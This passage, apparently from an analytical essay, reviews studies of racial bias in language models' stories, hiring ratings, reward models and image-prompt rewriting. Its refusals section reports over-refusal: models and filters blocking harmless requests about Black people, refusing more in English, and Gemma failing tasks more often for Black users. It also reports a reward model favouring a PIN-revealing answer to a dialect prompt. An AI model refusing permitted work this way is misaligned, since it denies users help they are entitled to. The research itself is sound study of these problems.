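- Replication with other models and on other dates, with the exact version recorded. Companies replace their models often, and a pattern in GPT-4 may have disappeared from its successors.

A 2023 hiring audit shows how much correcting for multiple tests can matter. *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2024) had GPT-3.5, then the free model behind ChatGPT, rate fictitious applicants for 1,920 real job vacancies in Flanders. Each vacancy came with 18 CVs that were identical except for the name, for a total of 34,560 ratings on a scale from 1 to 100. CVs with Black American names scored on average 1.8 points lower than those with Dutch names, and CVs with White American names scored about 1 point lower. Both differences remained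 statistically significant after the correction.

Black American women also seemed to suffer an extra penalty for being both Black and female. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, was 0.041, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Lippens then corrected for running many tests with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and each larger one by one fewer than the last. This raised the p-value to 0.660, so the audit provides no good evidence of the extra penalty.

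The audit also compares individual names. The average scores for two Central African men's names differed by 7 points, far more than the group averages did. But the 34,560 ratings were spread across 812 names, or about 43 each, and scores typically varied by about 13 points, so the average for a single name has a standard error of about 2 points. Among dozens of names in a group, some pairs would differ by several points by chance, and Lippens warns that there may be too few ratings for some of these comparisons.

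### Changing the temperature

Researchers often repeat an experiment at several temperatures to test whether a bias is a stable property of the model or an artifact of sampling. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), for example, uses five temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0.

The hiring audit used seven temperature settings from 0 to 1.5. Lippens found no significant effect of temperature on the ethnic differences, and took this as a hint that the bias came from the pretraining data. The test was weak at the high end, because fewer than 100 ratings per ethnic group used a temperature of 1.5. With so few ratings, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 2 points, which is as large as the penalty for Black American names. The audit therefore couldn't show whether the penalty disappeared at that setting.

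Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *SESGO*, tested six models with 4,156 Spanish prompts, many built around Latin American sayings. Some of the sayings are openly colonial, such as "A Black man without a master is like a child without a father". Each prompt describes two people and includes a question, such as which of them is lazy. The model can choose either person or answer that it doesn't know, which is the correct answer in the ambiguous version.

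They report that their bias scores were "remarkably stable" between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, except for those of DeepSeek R1. However, the score combines two quantities:

$$\text{score} = \pm\sqrt{(1 - \text{accuracy})^2 + (F_T - F_O)^2}$$

$F_T$ is the share of answers that wrongly disadvantage the marginalised group, and $F_O$ is the share that wrongly disadvantage the other group. Their difference shows which group the errors disadvantage more often and determines the sign of the score. When a model makes many mistakes, the score mostly measures accuracy.

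Llama 3.1 Instruct's score on ambiguous questions hardly moved, from 0.688 at the lowest temperature to 0.695 at the highest. But its lean against marginalised groups fell by about a fifth, from 16.8 to 13.2 percentage points, while it made slightly more mistakes overall. DeepSeek R1's score, by contrast, jumped from −0.08 to 0.09 between the two lowest temperatures because a tiny lean changed direction, although its errors hardly changed.

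On ambiguous questions, the other five models leaned against the marginalised groups at every temperature. The published temperature figures combine racial, gender and class bias with xenophobia, so they don't show whether racial bias in particular was stable.

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test in *B-score*, one where the unbiased result is known. They asked GPT-4o for a random digit between 0 and 9 in 1,000 separate conversations at each temperature setting. It answered 7 every time at a temperature of 0, about 70 percent of the time at 0.7, and about 40 percent of the time at 1.5, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. Raising the temperature reduced the bias but did not remove it.

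When Vo and colleagues repeated the question within a single conversation, so that the model's earlier answers could influence later ones, the digits became almost evenly distributed. The answers evened out less when they asked for opinions. On questions with four options, GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 89 to 68 percent of responses for opinions, and from 77 to 29 percent for random choices.

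A pattern can therefore be very stable across separate conversations and much weaker within one. Someone who asks for ten stories about Black women in the same chat might get more variety than ten people who each ask for one, although none of these experiments tested stories. Separate requests are probably closer to how most users encounter such stories.

Other tests of temperature had mixed results. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, answers about four personality traits differed significantly by skin tone at every temperature from 0.5 to 1.5. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers Nepali stereotypes, the average rate at which models agreed with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature went from 0 to 1. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that higher temperatures weakened the link between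 one model's choice of pronouns and cultural stereotypes when the prompt gave no extra context. Researchers who study stories therefore have to test whether temperature affects their results.

### What stability across temperatures rules out

A pattern that appears at temperatures of both 0 and 1 comes from the model's own probabilities. At 0, an ordinary language model always picks the most likely word, so chance in sampling did not produce the pattern. At 1, the program samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, so the pattern is not just the result of a low temperature making likely words even more likely.

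Repeated samples don't show how a pattern got into the model. If a company's graders had favored stories about resilient Black heroines, for example, the finished model would write such stories at every temperature, even if they had been rare in the training data.

Stable scores support only part of Robles and colleagues' conclusion that bias reflects patterns in "the models' weights and training data". For ordinary models, the test supports the claim about weights, which are the model's internal numbers. The claim about training data needs a different experiment, such as changing the data and retraining the model. For example, the persistence of GPT-4o's tendency to answer 7 doesn't show whether that tendency came from web pages or from post-training.

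### When the sampler changes who appears

Even the claim about weights can fail for diffusion language models, a newer kind of model that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. A program called the sampler selects which words to try and which blanks to fill first. In October 2026, two groups of researchers found that these selections can change the measured bias while the model stays the same.

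Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, studied stories about people in 60 occupations. They first measured what they call the model's belief, the probability it gives to "she" or "he" where the first pronoun is likely to appear, before it has generated any of the story. This closely matched the results from 120 stories per occupation sampled according to the model's probabilities. They then compared the belief with stories from the default sampler.

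For one prompt about a manager, the model LLaDA assigned 66 percent of its probability to the manager being a woman, but only 21 percent of the stories generated with the default sampler had a female manager.

One cause is a rule that favours the more common option. At each step the sampler draws a word for every blank, then keeps the words with the highest probabilities and discards the rest. Suppose "he" has a probability of 60 percent and "she" 40 percent. The sampler is more likely to discard "she" than "he" after drawing it, and discarding "she" leaves the blank to be drawn again, which gives "he" another chance. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more common option by about 2.3 in LLaDA, which would lower the chance of "she" from 40 percent to 22 percent.

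That rule alone would have produced more female managers, since the model gave women the higher probability. The other cause is the order in which the sampler fills in the blanks. It starts with the blanks that have the most certain predictions, and the words it writes there tend to make a man more likely before any pronoun appears. For occupations where this model gave men and women roughly equal probability, writing one word at a time produced 55 percent male characters, while the faster method of writing four at a time produced 80 percent.

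Raising the temperature did not remove the exaggeration. Che and colleagues measure it as a slope, which is 1 when the stories match the model's probabilities and higher when they exaggerate its tendencies. With the default rule for keeping words, LLaDA's slope stayed above 1.4 at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3. A researcher who looked only at the finished stories could have seen a bias that was stable across temperatures and wrongly attributed all of it to the model.

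The researchers also tried a remedy. They chose the character's gender at random and wrote the pronoun before anything else, which produced close to equal numbers of men and women. Stating the gender in the prompt had the same result, but it also changed the content of the stories. The share that remarked on the character's gender as unusual rose from under 0.5 percent to about 3 percent. Naming a character's race in a prompt may well have a similar effect, as markedness would predict.

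The researchers handled the other sources of variation more carefully than most. They had a language model label each character's gender, then checked the labels with a second model and with human readers of 300 stories, where kappa was 0.90. Their confidence intervals also account for similarity among stories about the same occupation.

Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, tested three diffusion models on 10,000 questions about social stereotypes, using 24 combinations of sampler settings. On ambiguous questions, each model's bias score changed by more than 40 percent depending on the settings. The ranking of the three models often changed too, so a company could make its model look the fairest by choosing settings that favor it. Training the models to be less biased lowered their bias scores on average, but much of the variation between settings remained.

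These results have limited relevance to the stories about Ana and Emily. Che and colleagues studied gender. Saito and colleagues included race, but it contributed little to the scores. LLaDA scored 0.03 for race or ethnicity and 0.47 for age, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. The models in both studies are also small, and most chatbots still write one token after another.

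The sampler had a much smaller effect on Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model that Che and colleagues included for comparison. Always choosing the most likely word raised its share of female characters only from 79 to 82 percent. The sampler is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the patterns in published stories, but it will need checking if diffusion models become common.

### Whether interpretive research has to replicate

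Bonil and colleagues would reject much of the checklist above as the wrong standard for their work. They argue that meaning depends on context and that researchers don't become objective by removing their own judgement. Following the methodologist Maxwell, they hold that validity is a property of conclusions, not methods, and that an interpretation should be judged by whether it is plausible and coherent in its context. They also cite Grieve, who argues that a linguistics study may fail to replicate because the social world naturally varies, not because its method was flawed.

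The team states that its small collection limits how far the findings generalise. It also warns that looking for recurring patterns can lead researchers to treat identities as fixed, which is close to the fault it finds in the models.

The defence works well for claims about what a passage means. A reader can argue from the text, for instance, that Ana's strength is a collective inheritance rather than a personal trait. Generating a thousand more stories would neither confirm nor refute that reading, but a better reading could refute it, for example by pointing to a sentence the analyst overlooked. The defence also covers claims about what a model can write, because one story is enough to show that Sabiá-2 can produce it.

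Counting individual features can miss how they combine, which careful reading can catch. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared models' answers to 193 survey questions with those of real people. Of the two methods tested, the one that came closer on individual questions was slightly worse at reproducing how answers to different questions go together, and neither came close to the human pattern. Similarly, a count of ambitious heroines in stories would include Amina but could miss the duty to inspire others that Bonil and colleagues noticed in her story.

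However, the defence doesn't cover claims about frequency, such as their statements that ancestry appears in almost all of the stories about Black women and that Black characters are rarely allowed to start over. Those claims require a count, because a reader who finds the interpretation of Ana's story convincing still doesn't know whether it applies to 25 of the other stories or 5.

The argument needs these claims about frequency. The harm it describes depends on how often the pattern occurs, as do the comparison with white women and any claim that the pattern holds across models or languages. Close reading can't establish that frequency, and it can't establish that the pattern was inherited from the training data, which is a claim about causes.

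Grieve's point about social variability applies less to language models than to people. A village will have changed by the time a researcher returns for a second round of interviews, but a model with fixed weights stays the same, and anyone who has the weights can use it to generate another thousand stories. This is still possible with Llama 3, which generated the story about Emily, because Meta has released its weights, but not with a chatbot whose maker has withdrawn the old version.

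Researchers can also combine the two approaches. According to Bonil and colleagues, Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long's study of college application essays combined interpretation with repeated coding and checks on agreement between coders. For the stories, the team's close reading could supply the definition of ancestral strength, including the difference between a grandmother who stands for a people and one who has a secret. Coders who don't know the heroine's race could then apply that definition to new stories from many prompts. If they couldn't agree on which grandmothers fit the definition, it would need more work before anyone used it to count stories.

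## Does the pattern come from the training data?

The fourth step of the colonial-discourse argument is that models write about ancestral strength because they learned to from their training data. Repeating a request can't test this, because the training documents, the graders' ratings and the wording of the request are the same for every story.

Researchers sometimes infer the cause of a pattern from its stability. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for stories about people at work. When they repeated the requests, the ethnic mix stayed within about 4 percentage points. This stability supports their conclusion that the skew is not sampling noise, but it does not show that the skew is "due to training data", as they also conclude.

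### Ranking the evidence

A match between word counts in the training data and in the model's outputs is the weakest useful evidence. If "Black woman" often occurs near "strength" in both, the documents may be the cause, but so may graders who share the habits of the people who wrote the documents. A mismatch counts against the simplest version of the claim, that a model repeats the most common pairings.

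A better test is to compare the same model before and after post-training. If the model already prefers a theme after pretraining alone, the graders used in post-training can't have introduced that preference. If the theme appears only after post-training, the pretraining documents weren't enough to produce it. Neither result shows which documents mattered.

The best evidence would come from training two models on deliberately different data while keeping everything else the same, including the architecture, the amount of text and any post-training. If their outputs differed more than those of two models trained on identical data usually do, the difference in data would be the cause. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on stories about Black people, so the existing evidence is weaker or concerns something else.

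### Where counts and outputs disagree

*The Pile* is a large open collection of text that developers have used to train many models. Its makers looked for the words most distinctive of each racial group, counting only words near phrases like "black man" or "white woman". According to *The Pile* (2021), the four most distinctive words for "black" were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". The words near these phrases were negative on average for every group, and most negative for "black". The makers think this probably reflects the contexts in which people use these phrases, such as news reports that describe a suspect.

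Models favour words like "strength" and "resilience" for Black women. These are very different from the words that most distinctively appear near "black" in a collection like this one, so the models were not just repeating those words. They may have learned that stories differ from crime reports, or post-training may have made them more positive. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar discrepancy when models wrote in dialect. Their text in African American English contained stereotypes about the speakers' upbringing, but it was more positive than text by people.

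The counts also depend on which part of the training data a researcher examines. *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) measured how often emotion words occurred with words for racial groups. The imbalance between Black and white Americans was negligible in English Wikipedia but large in a smaller collection used for later training.

Models trained on the same data can form different associations. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) lists the top word for each racial group in eight sizes of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on the same mixture of text. For Black people, the top word was "combed" in the largest model, and "glossy", "monster" and "thug" in the next three. A single top word is a noisy measure, but the variation suggests that a model's size affects what it learns from its data.

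### Fine-tuning on novels from seven decades

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, can change the model's biases. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) compared sentences about "us" with sentences about "them". The odds of a negative sentence were 1.9 times as high for "them" as for "us" before fine-tuning on partisan text, and about 6.5 times as high afterwards.

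Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, applied the same approach to fiction. They compiled BookPAGE, a collection of 593 novels, nearly all from American bestseller lists, with between 64 and 97 novels for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B on each decade's novels, for a total of 21 models.

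As a check, the researchers compared the names of people and places in the models' answers with those in the novels. For Llama and the 1950s novels, the overlap rose from 0.4 percent before fine-tuning to 23 percent afterwards, so the model had evidently learned something from the novels.

The researchers then had each model complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times each, and used GPT-4 to classify the answers. Their best-known result is that portrayals of women as leaders rose from 8 percent (4 of 50 answers) in the 1950s model to 22 percent (11 of 50) in the 2010s model. These figures come only from Llama's answers to the CEO sentence. A 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is about 0 to 28 percentage points.

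The other two models changed by different amounts, and on race the models disagreed even about the direction:

| Model | Female CEOs, 1950s and 2010s | Black mathematicians, 1950s and 2010s | Black surgeons, 1950s and 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8%, 22% | 28%, 6% | 24%, 26% |
| Gemini | 20%, 22% | 20%, 34% | 22%, 14% |
| Mixtral | 14%, 30% | 14%, 10% | 14%, 20% |

Madhusudan and colleagues highlight a fall in the share of Llama's mathematicians who are Black and connect it with the scarcity of Black scientists in contemporary fiction. But Gemini was trained on the same novels, and its share rose. They also describe the trends as consistent across models, but their own figures for mathematicians contradict this. Of the four traits they studied (gender, sexual orientation, religion and race), race varied the least.

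Llama's 1950s model described the mathematician as Black more often than white, 28 percent to 20, but that decade's bestsellers, mostly by white writers, are unlikely to have been full of Black mathematicians. The wording of the sentence is a more likely reason. In it, a science journal "identified" the mathematician "as being of the race of", and journals seldom mention a mathematician's race unless they consider it remarkable. The answers may therefore reflect this habit more than anything in the novels.

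The researchers argue that the biases come mainly from the novels, because the three models gave similar answers after being fine-tuned on them. For example, the nurse was a woman in 69 to 73 percent of answers, averaged over the decades. But chatbots that had never seen these novels would probably also have made most nurses women. Other answers differed widely between the models. When asked about the religion of someone behind a credit card fraud, Llama answered Islam in about 32 percent of cases, Mixtral in about 31 percent, and Gemini in 2 percent.

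A useful control would have been a model fine-tuned on the same number of novels drawn from all seven decades. Without one, the effect of a decade's attitudes is hard to separate from the effect of fine-tuning on any fiction.

Even with that control, fine-tuning would be weak evidence of where an ordinary chatbot's habits come from. It shows that certain texts can shift a model's answers when the model trains on them last and in concentrated form. The same novels might have much less influence when mixed with trillions of other tokens. The three models had also already been through post-training, and fine-tuning may have undone some of it. Between 59 and 92 percent of each decade's novels were in Books3, a collection developers have used for pretraining, so the models had probably already trained on many of them.

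### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models from scratch on text from before a cut-off date. *Chronologic* (2026) notes that the training data for many of these models stop in the first third of the twentieth century, largely because copyright makes later text harder to obtain. The data therefore come from a period when European empires ruled much of the world.

Talkie is the most useful of these models for questions about cause. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation. This is close to the ideal comparison, in which two models differ only in their data.

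For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on books and records from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 percent of the text came from Harvard's library collections, and the researchers say that English-speaking regions outside the United States and Britain are not represented. This makes the training text a fairly literal version of Mudimbe's colonial library. Others have trained models on London texts from 1800 to 1875 and on Victorian British texts. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe a similar project in Zurich in *History LLMs*.

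None of these projects seems to have published a measurement of how its model describes colonised peoples. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie can produce offensive text, but they compare it with its twin on language, numeracy and knowledge.

The closest measurement comes from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents three small models trained on Polish text from before 1918, when Poland was still divided among three empires. Given the prompt "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who promotes drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. The largest imitated a demographic report and made up contradictory statistics.

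That prompt asked for the subject, so the researcher also gave the largest model 2,577 openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4 percent). The researcher read 32 of those 320 and judged 3 to be prejudiced. The true share of the 320 that was prejudiced could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent, and five newer language models that judged a similar set gave rates that varied more than sixfold. The model had learned such prejudice but rarely expressed it unprompted. Taking the 3 in 32 at face value, only about one in a hundred of all its continuations from these openings was prejudiced.

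Models trained on old texts are also an imperfect guide to old attitudes. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that the surviving texts over-represent literate people with ties to institutions. Talkie's answers also don't keep to a single period. When asked who the president is, it may name Herbert Hoover, but Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports another answer that named James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. Some later text also got through the filters, and Luo and colleagues suspect that later social values may have too, which would be harder to detect than a stray fact about Roosevelt.

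Researchers could still run a simple test with talkie and its twin by asking the base version of each to continue the opening of a story about a Black woman. The conversational version of talkie would be less suitable because Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern model, to judge its answers during post-training. If talkie's stories hardly ever gave the woman wise ancestors and the twin's often did, that theme would presumably come from more recent writing. If both often did, an older source would become more plausible. The comparison couldn't isolate the effect of colonial writing, since the two training collections differ in almost everything, including the scanning errors that make old text much harder to learn from.

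### Models built outside the United States

Bonil and colleagues found similar themes in stories by the Brazilian Sabiá models and by American models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested a wider range of models, 19 from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated. The paper concludes that this is a shared property of current models, not a product of one company's training methods.

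That conclusion seems right, but the 19 models are not independent of one another. Levine and colleagues observe that modern models are closely related because they all learned from the web, either directly or from text that other models had generated. A model trained on a chatbot's answers can also pick up the preferences of that chatbot's graders. If models from different companies show the same pattern, it is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one company, but it could still come from either pretraining or post-training.

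The pattern in Sabiá's stories has at least three possible explanations. One is shared data, because Portuguese web text includes translations and imitations of English text. Another is a shared base model, since Sabiá's developers trained an existing model further on Portuguese. The similarity might also come from Brazil's own colonial history. Brazil abolished slavery only in 1888, and its literature and newspapers have their own conventions for describing Black women.

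The Portuguese text probably explains at least the Brazilian settings of Sabiá's stories. To find out whether Brazilian text alone can produce the themes, someone would have to train a model from scratch on text by Brazilian writers, leaving out translations and model-generated text.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to retrain a model without the suspected documents. Researchers would mark two kinds of text in an open training collection: writing from the colonial period, and descriptions of Black people by outsiders. These descriptions need not be old. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025), for example, notes that commercial language technology still relies on missionaries' translations and grammars. The researchers would then train one model without the marked text and a control model with the same amount of other text removed.

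The control is needed because removing any large block of text changes a model. The text removed from the control should mention Black people about as often as the marked documents do, and be similar in length, subject and quality. If the marked documents contain half of all mentions of Africans and the control loses only cookery pages, the first model will have been trained on less text about Africans in general.

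Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ancestral strength appears in 60 percent of the control model's stories about Black women and 10 percent of those about white women. In a model trained without the colonial and outsider text, the shares are 35 and 9 percent. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 26, so the removed text would account for 24 points, provided that the difference is larger than chance would produce. To check that, the researchers would have to train each version several times from different random starting points. They could also keep half of the suspect text, or count it twice, and see whether the gap shrinks or grows accordingly.

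The stories would need blind coding, because a word list could easily mislead. *LLMpedia* (2026) uses word lists to measure how articles describe Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, and its list for "indigenous agency" includes "ancestral", "heritage", "community" and "resilience". That list would give Ana a high score for agency, even though Bonil and colleagues find her confined to those themes.

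Small versions of the experiment are affordable. Training the largest of the Polish models took 93 hours on one rented graphics card and cost about $67, so ten such runs would cost under $700. But that model can barely tell a story. In one sample, a servant knocks on the door after coming into the room. A convincing test would need a much larger model, which would cost more to train.

Marking the documents would be harder than paying for the computers. Web pages rarely state who wrote them, and programs that guess are unreliable, as the search for African American English showed. Even if the marked documents were removed and the themes persisted, Bonil and colleagues could answer that the remaining everyday language was colonial too. The experiment can count against their claim only if they specify beforehand which documents carry the discourse.

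It would help to train a third model with the mission reports but without recent inspirational writing about Black women, such as magazine profiles and publishers' blurbs. If Ana's ancestors disappeared from this model's stories but still appeared when the mission reports were removed, their immediate source would be modern. A critic could still argue that the modern writers inherited the theme from colonial ones, but historians would have to settle that question because retraining couldn't.

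### What a successful prompt implies

Dimgba and colleagues tried to correct the ethnic skew in chatbots' stories without changing the models. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo for 24 stories about each of 25 occupational groups, in which every character had an ethnicity and a gender. The target was for each of four ethnic groups to make up a quarter of the characters. Characters of Asian or Pacific Islander descent were the most common, and those of African or Hispanic descent were consistently under-represented.

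The researchers next showed each model its own results and asked it to explain them. They included its explanation in a new request for balanced stories. For comparison, they used a plain request for an "equal and balanced proportion" of ethnicities and genders.

The explanations seemed to help with ethnicity. Claude's most common combination of ethnicity and gender appeared at 1.8 times its target with the plain request and 1.3 times with the explanation, while its rarest rose from 0.5 to 0.7 times. GPT-4 improved much less. For gender alone, the results were mixed. Llama wrote equal numbers of men and women for 84 percent of the occupational groups after the plain request, but only 68 percent when it also had its explanation.

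Some of the improvement may not come from the explanations. The request that included them also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which the plain request did not. The main test measured those combinations of gender and ethnicity. A fair comparison would have used requests that differed only in the explanations.

The models' explanations are not evidence about causes either, because a model generates them without access to a record of its training. In answers about characters in management, Claude's explanation was Western media in its training data, Llama's was correcting a historical imbalance, and GPT-4's was a deliberate attempt at diversity. The researchers describe the explanations as "textual artifacts". They also report that simple questions often produced vague answers about patterns in training data, so they kept rephrasing the questions until they got more substantial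 answers.

If a model can write something other than the stereotype when asked, it had already learned to do so, and its training data can't have contained only the stereotype. But this doesn't show why it wrote the stereotype by default. Similarly, if a chatbot answers in English until someone asks for Portuguese, its good Portuguese doesn't show whether English was the default because of the training documents, the people who graded its answers, or an instruction the company added to every conversation.

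## Refusals, human ratings and hidden prompt rewriting

A model trained on perfectly balanced documents could still produce a narrow range of outputs, because companies keep shaping those outputs after pretraining. They block some requests and train the model towards answers that people rate highly, and many image generators rewrite a user's prompt before generating an image. If one of these stages causes a pattern on its own, better training documents won't remove it.

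### Scoring models and dialect

Post-training often uses human ratings indirectly. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A quirk in the reward model can therefore affect everything the chatbot writes.

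In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 openly available reward models prefer standard English to African American English. They started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a common test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a program to translate the prompts and answers into African American English by applying grammar and pronunciation rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. They also used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets in the dialect with standard English versions.

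The table gives preferences as Cohen's $d$, the average difference in score divided by a measure of how much scores vary. Here, a positive $d$ means that a model preferred standard English. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

| Comparison | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|
| The same answers in both versions, machine-translated | $d$ = 0.44 to 1.03 |
| The same texts in both versions, written by people | $d$ = −0.65 to 0.34 |
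| Answers to a prompt in standard English | $d$ = 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Answers to a prompt in African American English | $d$ = 0.34 to 0.85 |

On the translated texts, every model gave higher scores to standard English, even when the user had written in the dialect. The models' accuracy at picking the better answer also fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

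The texts written by people gave a different result. Six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. The translation program may be part of the reason, since speakers had rated the naturalness of its pronunciation rules at only 3 out of 5, and reward models could be penalizing odd spelling. But tweets without a prompt are also unlike the text that reward models normally score, so neither test is ideal. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found a similar inconsistency. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated word fragments found only in the dialect than to those found only in standard English, but longer reasoning texts in the dialect scored lower on some tasks and with some models.

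A chatbot trained with a reward model that gives the dialect lower scores would probably use it less, which would be erasure. Mire and colleagues didn't train any chatbots, however, or study plots. To test whether reward models favour stories with wise ancestors, researchers could have them score two equally well-written stories about a Black woman, one about her resilience and one about her career in tax law, and then repeat the comparison with a white woman.

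### Refusing harmless requests

A filter against racist output can block ordinary requests because racist and ordinary requests can contain the same words. In an invented example, 2,000 of 100,000 requests mention Black people, and 100 of those 2,000 (5 percent) ask for something racist, compared with 0.5 percent of all other requests. A filter that sorts requests only by whether they mention Black people, and blocks any with more than a 3 percent chance of being harmful, will block all 2,000, including 1,900 harmless ones.

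Real filters also take the rest of the sentence into account, but a short request such as "a story about a Black woman" provides little other context. Such a filter could explain the refused stories that Barroso da Silveira and Lima reported, as Rettberg and Wigers suggested. Black characters would then be missing because of caution about racism, regardless of what colonial text the model had learned from.

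In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences in English and the same sentences in Swahili. Each sentence combined a description of a person with one of 50 openings, such as "A [description] is known for". GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. Of the 169 it refused, 104 were about race or ethnicity. Gemini refused none in either language.

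The study reports a 17.8 percent refusal rate for "Black person", but this seems to be that phrase's share of all refusals, since it equals 30 out of 169. If each description appeared once with each opening, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 sentences about a Black person.

Zhang and colleagues call these sentences neutral and the refusals false. That is debatable, because completing "A Black person tends to" almost requires a generalisation, so refusing to finish it is reasonable. A request for a story would be a fairer test. The difference between languages is more informative. It suggests that the refusals depend on English wording, probably because developers do most of their safety training in English.

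The refusals may also have made GPT-5.2 look less biased. Its completions about race contained stereotypes 39.2 percent of the time in English and 51.2 percent in Swahili. Judging by the study's statistics, there were about 600 such sentences per language, so the model refused about one in six of the English ones. If the study counted refusals as free of stereotypes, leaving them out would raise the English figure to about 47 percent and shrink the gap between the languages from 12 points to 4.

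Image generators vary even more. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44.0 percent of prompts in the race category, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed on only 0.3 percent of all requests. Some of the refused prompts would be hard for a person to illustrate too, such as "Bangladesh's social environment toward women". In its chat interface, the Google model sometimes replied to such prompts with text, so it may have processed them as questions. None of the refused prompts that Dai and colleagues print mentions Black people. In *CuRe* (2025), a test of how well generators depict different cultures, OpenAI's older DALL-E 3 produced images for 97.6 percent of the food prompts but only 33.5 percent of the prompts about people.

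The user's own identity can also affect whether a model completes a task. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) had users introduce themselves as a Black or a white man before asking for help with a sentence. Google's Gemma 3 failed to complete the task 7.5 percentage points more often for the Black user, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused anyone. Across all conditions, only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. In the rest, it evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, which looks more like confusion than caution. Even so, the failure rate should not depend on the user's race.

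These differences between companies make it hard to generalise about refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that the choice of model affected false refusals more than any other factor it tested, including the task and the identity in the prompt. Newer models mostly refused less than their predecessors, though newer versions of Gemma refused more.

### Rewriting the request

Several commercial image generators use a language model to expand a user's request into a longer description, then generate the image from that description. Ordinary users usually can't switch this off or see the rewritten prompt, but some companies return it to software developers.

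Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, used that access to audit the rewriting separately from the pictures. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 short English descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room", in areas including work, religion and policing. For each of 31 pairings of a place with a language used there, such as Italy and Italian, the researchers added the place to every description and translated the result. Including the originals, this gives 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Native speakers checked the translations.

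They submitted the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, to Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and to OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5 in April 2026. These are some of the results, with the requests in English:

| Request | System | What the rewriting added |
|---|---|---|
| An opposition politician in Australia | DALL-E 3 | The Sydney Opera House and a koala |
| A person doing sports in Egypt | DALL-E 3 | The Nile and the pyramids |
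| A lawyer in Finland | GPT-Image | Snow-dusted buildings and a flag motif |
| A family | DALL-E 3 | A picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children of other ethnicities |

The first measure in the audit applies the idea of markedness. A program turns each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, and compares the version for a place with the version that names no place:

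$$\text{markedness} = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{no place}},\, e_{\text{place}})$$

Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, which gives a score of 0 and means that naming the place changed nothing. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, so a living room with no place named is apparently close to an American one. Britain had the next lowest average. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa also scored high.

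Some marking is desirable, since a living room in Morocco should differ from one in Ohio. The second measure therefore captures flattening, where the same few words appear whatever the subject. It averages the share of the vocabulary added for a place that is distinctive of that place and the share of the 280 prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

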